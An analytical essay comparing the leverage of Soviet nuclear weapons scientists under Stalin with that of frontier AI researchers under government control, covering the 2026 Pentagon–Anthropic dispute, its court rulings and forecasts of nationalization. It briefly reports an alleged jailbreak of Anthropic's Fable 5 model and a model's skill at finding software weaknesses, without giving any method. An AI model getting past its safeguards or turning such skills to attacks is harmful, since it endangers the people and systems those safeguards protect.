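# What Soviet Weapons Scientists' Experience Implies for AI Researchers' Leverage Under State Control

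## Who were the Soviet weapons scientists, and what counts as leverage?

Soviet weapons scientists were the physicists, chemists and engineers who designed nuclear weapons for the Soviet Union between 1942 and its collapse in 1991. They worked in secret for a single employer, the state, and gave it an atomic bomb in 1949 and hydrogen bombs in 1953 and 1955. Some of them later tried to change how the government tested these weapons and what it planned to do with them. Their experience is relevant to frontier AI researchers, the scientists and engineers who build or test the most capable AI models, because a government could take control of AI work in some of the same ways, by owning it, directing it to military uses or making it secret. The Soviet case, which spans almost fifty years, can help answer whether the people who build a powerful technology keep any say over it under such conditions.

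### The bomb project, 1942–1955

The Soviet bomb project drew on a strong existing physics community. David Holloway, the Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, traces most of the key scientists to Leningrad and to Abram Ioffe's institute there (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). By 1941 two Leningrad physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. The German invasion that June halted the work before they could publish.

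Soviet uranium research resumed on a small scale in the middle of the war. An order of 28 September 1942 told the Academy of Sciences to report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb was possible (quoted in Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*). In April 1943 the Academy founded Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. A year later the laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists (Shamberg, 2001, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*). As late as May 1945 Kurchatov was asking for only about 400 more people.

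The Soviet Union expanded its bomb project after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the attack, a decree of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a Special Committee with authority over everything from uranium prospecting to the bomb itself. Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the secret police and foreign intelligence, chaired the committee, and two of its nine members were scientists. The decree also created a subordinate First Chief Directorate, in effect a secret ministry that ran the laboratories, mines and factories. No outside organization or person could interfere in the Directorate's work, or ask about it, without special permission.

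Beria was good at the job. Shamberg describes him as an energetic manager who toured the sites and got them what they needed, and says his staff all knew he could send them from a laboratory to a prison camp. The party leadership abolished the Special Committee on 26 June 1953, three months after Stalin's death, at the same meeting where Beria's rivals had him arrested.

The weapons came from Design Bureau No. 11, which the government founded on 9 April 1946 at Sarov, a settlement east of Moscow. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov recount in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* that the state took roughly 100 square kilometres for the site and that Sarov then disappeared from every map published in the country. Under the code name Arzamas-16, it became a closed city, built around secret work, with guarded entry and restricted movement. Even top-secret orders called the bomb a "jet engine".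 The bureau's leaders had to report to the Special Committee every month, and they missed their first deadline for a test, 1 January 1948, by twenty months.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. The design followed the American plutonium bomb, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had described to Soviet intelligence. Soviet work on hydrogen bombs, which use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and release far more energy, relied less on spying. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, the "layer cake", used layers of fissile material and fusion fuel and yielded about 400 kilotons in August 1953. A two-stage design, which designers could scale up much further, yielded 1.6 megatons in November 1955.

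By then the project was enormous. Holloway cites official figures for 1951 that show more than 600,000 people involved in one way or another:

| Work | People in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Uranium mining in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Uranium prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | more than 100,000 |
| Construction | more than 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment plants, plutonium production and similar sites | about 100,000 |

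Roughly five in six of these people worked in mining or construction. Many of the construction workers of the late 1940s were prisoners, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. Even in the last row of the table, most people must have been plant operators or support staff. Only a tiny group of scientists at the top could plausibly have swayed a decision, and "the scientists" refers to that group from here on.

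### The people and the leaders

Igor Kurchatov was the scientific director of the whole project until his death in 1960, and both Beria and the physicists relied on him. His assistant Igor Golovin remembered him as a man of many layers who joked easily and could keep completely silent about whatever he had to. Yulii Khariton, who had taken his doctorate at Cambridge, led the scientific work at Arzamas-16 from 1946 to 1992. Khariton's early collaborator Yakov Zeldovich became one of the main theorists of both the atomic and the hydrogen bomb.

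Andrei Sakharov, a younger theorist, joined the hydrogen bomb work in 1948 and came up with the layer cake design. He later became the country's most famous dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. Pyotr Kapitsa, an experimental physicist who had spent more than a decade at Cambridge, served with Kurchatov on the Special Committee for its first few months. Lev Landau, the leading theorist at Kapitsa's institute in Moscow, had spent a year in Stalin's prisons before the war and later led a group that did calculations for the bombs. Evgeny Velikhov, from a later generation, was a plasma physicist, not a bomb designer, and advised Mikhail Gorbachev on arms control in the 1980s.

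Final authority over the project lay with the country's political leaders:

- Joseph Stalin, dominant from the late 1920s until his death in March 1953
- Georgy Malenkov, prime minister from March 1953 to February 1955, in an uneasy shared leadership
- Nikita Khrushchev, head of the Communist Party from September 1953 to October 1964
- Leonid Brezhnev, October 1964 to November 1982
- Yuri Andropov, November 1982 to February 1984
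- Konstantin Chernenko, February 1984 to March 1985
- Mikhail Gorbachev, March 1985 to December 1991

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Someone who dislikes what an organization is doing can leave or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory on that choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, calling the two responses exit and voice. In a later essay with the same title, Hirschman (1980) used the example of a food company. If its product starts to taste worse, customers buy another brand. If the product turns out to be a health hazard, they protest. Loyalty is an attachment that makes leaving harder. A customer who grew up with the brand may write an angry letter before trying a rival's.

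Voice can also convey more than exit. A company that loses a customer learns only that something is wrong, and may not learn even that if new customers arrive as fast as old ones leave. A customer who complains can explain the problem in detail. Voice usually takes time and effort, and most people would rather someone else complained. But Hirschman argued that where the public interest is at stake, some people come to find the effort rewarding in itself. That helps explain why a scientist with a comfortable post might risk it by speaking out about fallout or nuclear war.

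Exit, voice and loyalty take different forms in a secret weapons project. For a scientist, exit means refusing to join, resigning or defecting. A food company loses sales when customers leave, but the Soviet state had no domestic competitor in bomb-making, so a scientist's departure hurt it only if the person was hard to replace. Voice can be an internal warning, which is a memo, letter or personal plea that stays among officials and leaders, or public dissent, which is open criticism addressed to people outside the project and the government. Loyalty was strong. Sakharov never renounced his early work, and explained in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had believed the country needed a deterrent and that the world was safer with more than one nuclear power. A person who thinks that way has reason to stay in the project and argue about how it is run.

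### Leverage, and what looks like it

Leverage here means the power to change a decision about how a technology is built, tested or used. Soviet weapons scientists had several other advantages that outsiders easily mistake for leverage.

Soviet weapons scientists were privileged. *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946) records an hour-long meeting at the Kremlin that January with Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Stalin remarked that scientists were too modest to notice how badly they lived, and that the state could afford to let several thousand people live "better than very well", with their own cars and country houses. At Arzamas-16, staff received high wages, good housing and extra food while the rest of the country was still on ration cards. Yet the Kremlin conversation also turned to doubts about whether four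 eminent physicists, including Kapitsa, were working for the good of the Motherland. Stalin was offering rewards for delivering a bomb, but nothing in the notes suggests that he was offering scientists a say in what to do with it.

Technical autonomy is easy to confuse with leverage because it involves making decisions. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had themselves decided to copy the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. That was an important choice, but it concerned how to build the bomb, and Stalin had already set the goal and the pace. The 1945 decree formalized this division. It created a Technical Council, in which eight of the eleven members were scientists, and confined it to a "preliminary examination" of scientific and technical matters. The Special Committee, where scientists had two seats, made the decisions and sent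 the larger ones to Stalin for approval. The boundary between technical autonomy and leverage is not always clear, since a cleaner or smaller bomb does less harm to people far from the test site. A design choice counts as leverage when it changes an outcome that the leaders cared about and would otherwise have settled differently.

Access to leaders also counts as leverage, because an internal warning has no chance without it, but the warning still has to persuade someone. Kapitsa wrote about a hundred letters to Stalin and other leaders over his lifetime. Stalin apparently read the ones addressed to him but replied only twice. In one letter, from November 1945, Kapitsa complained that Beria was conducting an orchestra without being able to read the score. Shamberg observes that Beria stayed in charge and treated scientists no differently afterwards.

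Three questions help separate leverage from these advantages: what the scientists asked for, what the leaders decided, and whether the leaders would probably have made the same decision without the scientists. The last question matters most, because scientists sometimes got what they wanted for reasons that had nothing to do with them.

The growth of the project is an example. In September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria pleading for more support, according to a summary in the University of Maryland Digital Archive. Within a year the bomb was the country's first priority, so Kurchatov did very well on the first two questions. But Stalin made that decision in the two weeks after Hiroshima. He had left the project small through three years of reports from spies and physicists. The letter may have helped before then, when Beria took over the project at the end of 1944 and the work sped up, although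 Holloway attributes the takeover to Beria's habit of collecting things to control. The crash programme would very likely have happened without the letter.

The scientists' leverage over the hydrogen bomb decision is harder to judge. In the summer of 1949 the leading physicists met at Arzamas-16, concluded that such a weapon was probably possible and recommended going ahead. Beria was busy with the coming atomic test and did nothing. More than half a year after the recommendation, at the end of January 1950, President Truman announced that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb. This prompted Beria to ask Kurchatov and others for draft decrees, which Stalin signed before the end of February. In the covering letter Beria argued that the Soviet Union needed the weapon because its enemy was going to have it. The scientists' work in 1948 and 1949 was indispensable, since without it Beria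 would have had much less to approve, but they seem to have had little part in the decision itself.

These two cases are unusually clear because we know the order of events and, for the hydrogen bomb, the reason Beria gave. Many others are less clear. The Special Committee's papers run to more than 300,000 pages, and Goncharov and colleagues write that researchers had practically no access to them for more than forty years. A 1995 presidential decree ordered the publication of documents on the weapons programme, but only for the years up to 1954, before most of the disputes over testing and use. Much of the evidence for the later period comes from memoirs and interviews, often those of the scientists whose influence is in question.

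Even honest witnesses can remember the same conversation differently. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, remembered Stalin thanking Truman, and Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod. Since three people in the room disagreed about one short reply, a scientist's recollection of having changed a leader's mind needs other evidence, such as a dated document or a change of policy that nothing else explains.

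## How much control do governments already have over frontier AI?

State control means government power over who builds a technology, what it is used for, and who may know about it. The Soviet bomb project combined state ownership, military direction and secrecy, but these need not occur together. Ioffe's institute in Leningrad belonged to the state before the war, but its physicists still published their results. In 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, was privately owned and regularly published research, but it also supplied a special version of Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies.

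Each form of control limits researchers in a different way. If the state owns every laboratory, a researcher who resigns cannot join a rival without leaving the country. If the military directs the work, it can use the product for a purpose its makers never agreed to. Secrecy can make public dissent a crime, and it prevents outsiders from checking the dissenter's claims.

The United States has used military direction the most, secrecy a little and ownership hardly at all. The table lists the main means of control from mildest to most forceful.

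| Means of control | Has the US government used it on frontier AI companies? |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Yes. A 2023 order made it compulsory; most sharing is now voluntary |
| Pre-release access | Yes, through a voluntary channel since June 2026 |
| Procurement | Yes. The Pentagon wants every AI contract to allow "any lawful use" |
| Blacklisting | Yes, against Anthropic. Two courts disagree about whether it was legal |
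| Orders under the Defense Production Act | Only to require reporting. The Pentagon threatened to go further |
| Classification | In part, for military versions of models and some testing |
| Seizure | No |

### Reporting, early access and release

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of powerful AI models share their safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Companies have since submitted models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic took part first, and Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI joined later. The department published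 a web page about the newcomers but soon took it down, a sign, according to the article, that the policy was unsettled.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on early access, after withdrawing a first version in late May. It created a voluntary 30-day channel for companies to let federal officials test a model before release. Companies don't need a licence or government approval to release a model. The tests use classified benchmarks, so a company's researchers may not learn everything the government finds about their model. The scheme may be less voluntary in practice, since several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access and regular consultation before every major launch.

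Around the same time, the government went beyond testing and ordered a temporary restriction on a finished product. Anthropic had held back its most capable model, Mythos, from the general public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Claude Fable 5 was the version of Mythos 5 meant for the public. According to Anthropic, officials believed they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, but gave no evidence or specifics. The press reported that Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, had alerted the government. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

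Much of the Fable 5 episode is still classified or disputed, so it is hard to say who was right about the danger. The Cairo Review focuses on who had the authority to decide. It finds no clear answer, and concludes that the White House, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and AI companies improvised a process. Anthropic's staff had built and tested the model and the company had judged it ready, but the government's judgement prevailed for a time. This loss of leverage required neither a change of ownership nor a military contract.

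AI companies have also made voluntary commitments to the White House, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These measures might strengthen researchers' voice, since employees could also take concerns to the auditors, but that depends on what the auditors may see and whom they report to.

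### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also exert control as a customer by refusing to buy unless the seller accepts its terms. The Pentagon tried this with Anthropic in the winter of 2025–26. When that failed, it threatened the company and then blacklisted it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account, including a long list of facts that neither side disputed.

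Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon had been good. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was fairly permissive. It allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

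Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it had no technical means of enforcing these limits or shutting the model off once it was running on military systems. Its leverage depended on the Pentagon's willingness to sign a contract and keep to it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of joining a new military AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal decisions and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful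 use" clause. That month Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on both uses, and newspapers reported the disagreement.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said he had many other vendors, none of whom would ever hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on military systems, and cut it off from everyone who did business with the Pentagon. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The threats conflicted, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to it.

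Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within hours. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, sent the company stop-work orders.

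The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here", but they never closed the deal. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, signed its own agreement with the Pentagon.

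The answers to the three questions used for the Soviet cases are mixed in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic asked for two limits on how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon rejected them, kept its "any lawful use" policy, and had another supplier within days. Anthropic's refusal to drop the limits kept it from endorsing the two uses they would have ruled out, but there is no sign that it changed the Pentagon's plans for either one.

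Anthropic kept some bargaining power because it had a product the government wanted. In April senior White House officials held talks with Amodei about collaborating on Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly deploying it. By May the administration was defending the blacklist in court while looking for ways to adopt Mythos against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But this leverage belonged to the company's leadership. Other AI workers could only support the company from outside, as some OpenAI and Google employees did by filing a brief in their personal capacities.

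### Two laws, two courts, two answers

Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court, an option Kapitsa did not have when he complained to Stalin about Beria. It filed two lawsuits on 9 March 2026 because Hegseth had relied on two laws with similar purposes. One, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law in a federal trial court in San Francisco, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to actions under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

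Anthropic initially won in court. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the two bans and the section 3252 designation while the case went on, but she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from someone else.

On 8 April, however, three D.C. Circuit judges declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, although they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and agreed to hear the case quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI technology during a war. MeriTalk reported that they also found Anthropic had not shown that the case had chilled its speech so far.

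Lin's full ruling, issued on 27 August, went against the government on nearly everything. She held that the bans and the designation were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that the company should have had a chance to respond first, and that Hegseth had gone beyond what section 3252 allows. She relied largely on evidence from the government's own files. The entire official rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, but the government's lawyers later backed away from this, and nobody disputed that Anthropic lacked the access to do so. That left the claim that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic lost only one claim outright,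 that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The timing of the threats matters to anyone deciding whether to object publicly. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had held to its restrictions for two years while receiving praise and high-level clearances, and that nobody at the Pentagon raised a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. In her view, the government negotiated over Anthropic's private refusal and punished the company for its public criticism. The government denied this, saying it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. The record supports Lin's account of the sequence of events, but it cannot show what would have happened to a company that refused and never spoke to the press.

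On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, and rejected the free-speech and due-process claims, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Much of the case depended on the word "manipulate", which the 2018 act's definition of a supply-chain risk uses where section 3252 has "subvert". The majority read the word as requiring no bad motive, so what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had in mind saboteurs who act by deception, not a contractor that openly enforces the terms of its contract.

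Henderson worried that the majority's reading would make any supplier a security risk if it is able and willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA takes up this point in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning that the government could use the act to coerce suppliers. CCIA is not neutral, since it is a technology trade association and filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But if the ruling stands, a company whose staff persuade it to limit military use will risk more than the loss of one contract.

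For now both rulings apply. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own supply chain under the 2018 act, while the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic remain unlawful under Lin's decision. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Contractors may not wait for the outcome, since lawyers writing in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised them to consider whether to give up Anthropic's products altogether.

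Hegseth never carried out his other threat, which was to use the Defense Production Act to make a company hand over a product on terms it had refused. That would have gone much further than using the act to demand a report. He never issued the order, so no judge had to decide whether the act allows it.

### Classification, equity stakes and seizure

Classification would change researchers' position more than any contract dispute. Researchers need a security clearance to see secret information, and the state can withdraw it. If their whole field were classified, they would need the government's continuing approval to work in it, whoever employed them. The government has not classified the whole field of AI, but secrecy has grown around particular activities, such as the military's use of Claude and the tests under the June order. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with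 firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography.

State ownership has come up mainly as a financial idea. In early June 2026, Trump expressed interest in the public holding equity stakes in leading AI companies. The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is a recent precedent. That summer, the Cairo Review still described the AI idea as an apparent proposal, with no settled terms. A minority stake would not by itself put officials in charge of a laboratory. Its effect on researchers would depend on whether it came with board seats or a say over how the company uses its models.

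Outright seizure is still only a matter of contingency planning. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A takeover would raise hard questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution, and would be complicated by the leading laboratories' close ties to cloud computing, chip supply and consumer products. The government can get much of what it wants without a takeover by treating AI companies like arms manufacturers, which are privately owned but depend on public contracts and employ people with security clearances.

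### How China steers its laboratories

China's government has far more power over private companies than Washington does, so it has less need to take them over. Chinese AI developers must file and register their models. The state can subject them to cybersecurity reviews, decide who gets computing power, and communicate what it wants through its purchasing and Communist Party channels. State-owned enterprises are investing more in computing and forming partnerships with private developers. The Cairo Review calls the result "state steering". A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy.

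The argument against seizure is mostly that China's best laboratories rely on elite engineers who could work elsewhere, on open exchange with other researchers, and on the freedom to change products quickly in response to customers. A nationalized laboratory might lose its strongest researchers and spend its time reporting to officials, and could then fall behind even with priority access to the state's computing power. The Chinese government seems to know this, since its policy documents emphasize attracting talent, reforming pay and letting people move between companies and research institutes. If this is right, Chinese researchers have a little implicit leverage, because the state holds back partly for fear that they would leave or do worse work.

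The Soviet bomb counts against this argument, since Beria's project succeeded under complete state ownership and the threat of prison camps. But his physicists had a proven American design to follow, whereas a state-controlled frontier AI laboratory would have to discover what works while competing with rivals still free to hire researchers.

Military direction is harder to assess in China. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry, but China publishes so little about its armed forces that such involvement could go unreported. By contrast, the Review says Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. If a Chinese laboratory objected to military work, the state would probably prevail. Official Chinese statements on military AI give the state final authority,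 which, according to the analysis, leaves no room for a private company to veto a military use on moral grounds.

Beijing might take harder measures if a single laboratory became indispensable and resisted guidance, or if war over Taiwan seemed close. Even then, it would probably begin with tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions. A company could keep its name and shareholders but become a state project in practice.

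### Two forecasts of nationalization

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build superhuman AI. He reasoned that once officials grasped how powerful the technology was, they would not leave it to start-ups. He expected the project to resemble the Manhattan Project, with frontier research brought together under government control and military-grade security. He allowed that companies might take part through defence contracts or a joint venture, so he was predicting government control more than government ownership.

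The rival forecast from the same year is soft nationalization, in which government control of AI companies grows gradually while they remain privately owned. The forecast rests on three claims. First, American politicians believe that private competition gave the country its lead, and would be afraid of losing it. Second, several frontier laboratories belong to corporations worth more than a trillion dollars, which would be ruinously expensive to buy and very hard to break up. Third, the government can satisfy nearly all its security concerns with lighter measures, such as inspections, licences for large training runs, limits on customers or seats on company boards, so it would take full ownership only as a last resort.

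Events so far fit the forecast of soft nationalization better than Aschenbrenner's. The US government has gained early access to new models, restricted one release and extracted promises about safety teams and auditors, all without taking over a laboratory. But the soft nationalization forecast is so broad that almost any increase in government involvement would support it. Aschenbrenner's forecast is easier to prove wrong, and its deadline has not arrived.

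The dispute with Anthropic doesn't fit either forecast neatly. In both, a government draws AI companies closer because their work is too important to leave alone. The harshest measure of 2026 instead pushed a company away, because the company wanted to limit what the military could do with its product. Soft nationalization also suggests an orderly progression from mild measures to strong ones, but the Pentagon skipped several steps. Hegseth went from an ultimatum to a blacklist in three days, and the paperwork came later.

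Some of the pressure towards state control comes from the AI companies themselves. The Cairo Review argues that when their leaders compare AI to nuclear weapons, or withhold a model as too dangerous to release, they strengthen the case for government control. Researchers who warn about a technology's risks in order to slow it down can likewise give the state a reason to take it over.

The same analysis names four developments that could push Washington towards harder control:

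- a model with plainly dangerous abilities, for example in hacking or biology
- a major advance that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a Chinese breakthrough

Mythos went some way towards the first. The third bears most directly on leverage, which it can increase or reduce. An armed service that relies on a model in its daily operations has good reason to listen to the people who can maintain and improve it, but equally good reason to make sure they cannot leave or switch it off.

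## What protected Soviet scientists, and are AI researchers as hard to replace?

A government that depends on a few experts has reason both to look after them and to find substitutes. Stalin's government did both with its physicists. In the late 1940s it needed them so badly for the bomb that it spared them much of the repression it inflicted on other scientists. By the end of 1955 the state had working designs for atomic and hydrogen bombs, a younger generation of designers and a second weapons laboratory, and it could have lost almost any one physicist and continued the work.

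### The conference that never met

In the winter of 1948–49, Soviet physicists and philosophers were preparing a national conference to attack "idealism" in physics, which Soviet philosophy defined as the error of treating mind as more basic than matter. Quantum mechanics and relativity were suspect because some Western physicists interpreted them in ways that gave the observer a special role. The organizers held dozens of preparatory meetings, where some speakers attacked eminent colleagues by name. The authorities cancelled the conference days before it was due to open on 21 March 1949.

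In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway gives two accounts of why the conference was called off. In one, Beria asked Kurchatov whether quantum mechanics and relativity really were idealist, and Kurchatov answered that if the country rejected them, it would have to reject the bomb too. In the other, several leading physicists asked Beria to stop the conference because it would harm the project. Beria took the request to Stalin, who agreed and supposedly said, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later."

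The evidence for this famous remark is second-hand at best, because it rests on Beria's version of a private conversation, which physicists then passed on. Beria had something to gain from telling the story, since it reminded the physicists that he had saved them and that they were still in danger. The reason for the cancellation is also less certain than the story suggests. The timing fits, because the first atomic test was only five months away, but the organizers were also quarrelling badly among themselves, and some historians of Soviet science give that more weight.

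Soviet geneticists had no bomb project to protect them. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected genetics and claimed that crops could pass on traits they acquired from their surroundings. In August 1948 he told the national academy of agricultural sciences that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had personally edited. Universities and institutes then dismissed geneticists, shut their laboratories and stopped teaching the subject. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had already died in prison in 1943. Genetics recovered its official standing only after Khrushchev fell in October 1964.

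Geneticists were useful too, in a country that often went hungry. But Stalin thought he had a substitute for them, because Lysenko promised better harvests sooner. Bad harvests have many possible causes, so Lysenko could fail for years and blame the weather or saboteurs. A bomb built on bad physics would fail visibly on the day of the test, and the Americans had already shown that good physics worked. The physicists' protection therefore depended both on their usefulness and on Stalin's belief that nobody else could deliver what they could.

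The bomb project even protected a few geneticists. Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, whom the secret police had sent to a labour camp, studied the effects of radiation at a secret laboratory in the Urals in the years after 1947. He was a prisoner for part of that time, but he could do genetics while free colleagues were losing their posts.

### What the protection covered

Being needed could save a scientist who had criticized official doctrine. Lev Altshuler, a physicist at Arzamas-16, openly criticized Lysenko and defended genetics, and a party group came to investigate. Khariton told Beria that the laboratory needed Altshuler. According to Holloway's interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Beria asked only, "You really need him?" Khariton said yes, and Altshuler kept his job, though the ban on genetics stayed in force.

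Khariton needed protection himself. He was Jewish, he had trained in England, Lenin's government had exiled his father, and his mother lived in Jerusalem. At a banquet in the late 1940s, one of Beria's secret policemen told Khariton that he received many letters denouncing him but believed none of them. Khariton also appointed people on ability, which drew a complaint in one personnel report that he paid too little attention to their politics. Beria tolerated all this because the work was going well. Holloway judges that Beria protected the project's Jewish scientists only as long as they were useful.

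The scientists understood that their safety depended on the bomb working, as a joke that went round after the 1949 test shows. In the joke, Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the bomb failed, and when it worked he used the same list for the medals, so that those marked for execution became Heroes of Socialist Labour. Nobody has found such a list, and Holloway doubts that it existed.

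Whether the protection would have covered opinions about policy is harder to say, because hardly anyone tested it while Stalin was alive. In the United States, the scientists on the government's main atomic advisory committee opposed building a hydrogen bomb in 1949, partly on moral grounds. Holloway finds nothing like that among the Soviet weapons scientists until 1955. People could decline to join the project, he says, but giving a moral reason in public would have been dangerous. (Kapitsa and Landau, who both withdrew from the work, are a separate case.)

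The way this protection worked gives reason to doubt that it would have covered objections to what the state did with the bomb. Kurchatov's reported answer to Beria was effective because the bomb could not work without relativity and quantum mechanics, and Khariton's was effective because the laboratory would have lost a good physicist. But Stalin could have ignored an objection to testing the bomb, or to threatening other countries with it, and still had a working weapon.

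### How the physicists became easier to replace

In the early years, Soviet leaders could not check the physicists' work, which made the physicists hard to do without. When Kurchatov started the first experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria asked, "Is that it?" and wanted to know how he could be sure it was running. On another visit, a physicist invited him to feel that a piece of plutonium was warm, and Beria objected that someone could have heated it up.

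Beria looked for other ways to check the scientists' work. Immediately after the 1949 test he drove to see Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had watched the American tests in the Pacific three years earlier, and asked whether this explosion had looked the same. The project also avoided relying on a single group of scientists. It brought in about 200 specialists from Germany, one of whom, Nikolaus Riehl, ran the production of uranium metal and received the country's highest honour. In 1948 it set two groups to work on a hydrogen bomb and gave only one of them, Zeldovich's, the material from Fuchs.

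Secrecy made some scientists feel more replaceable than they were. Kurchatov could not reveal which of his ideas came from spies, so many of his staff concluded that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Those who believed this were unlikely to think the project would stop without them.

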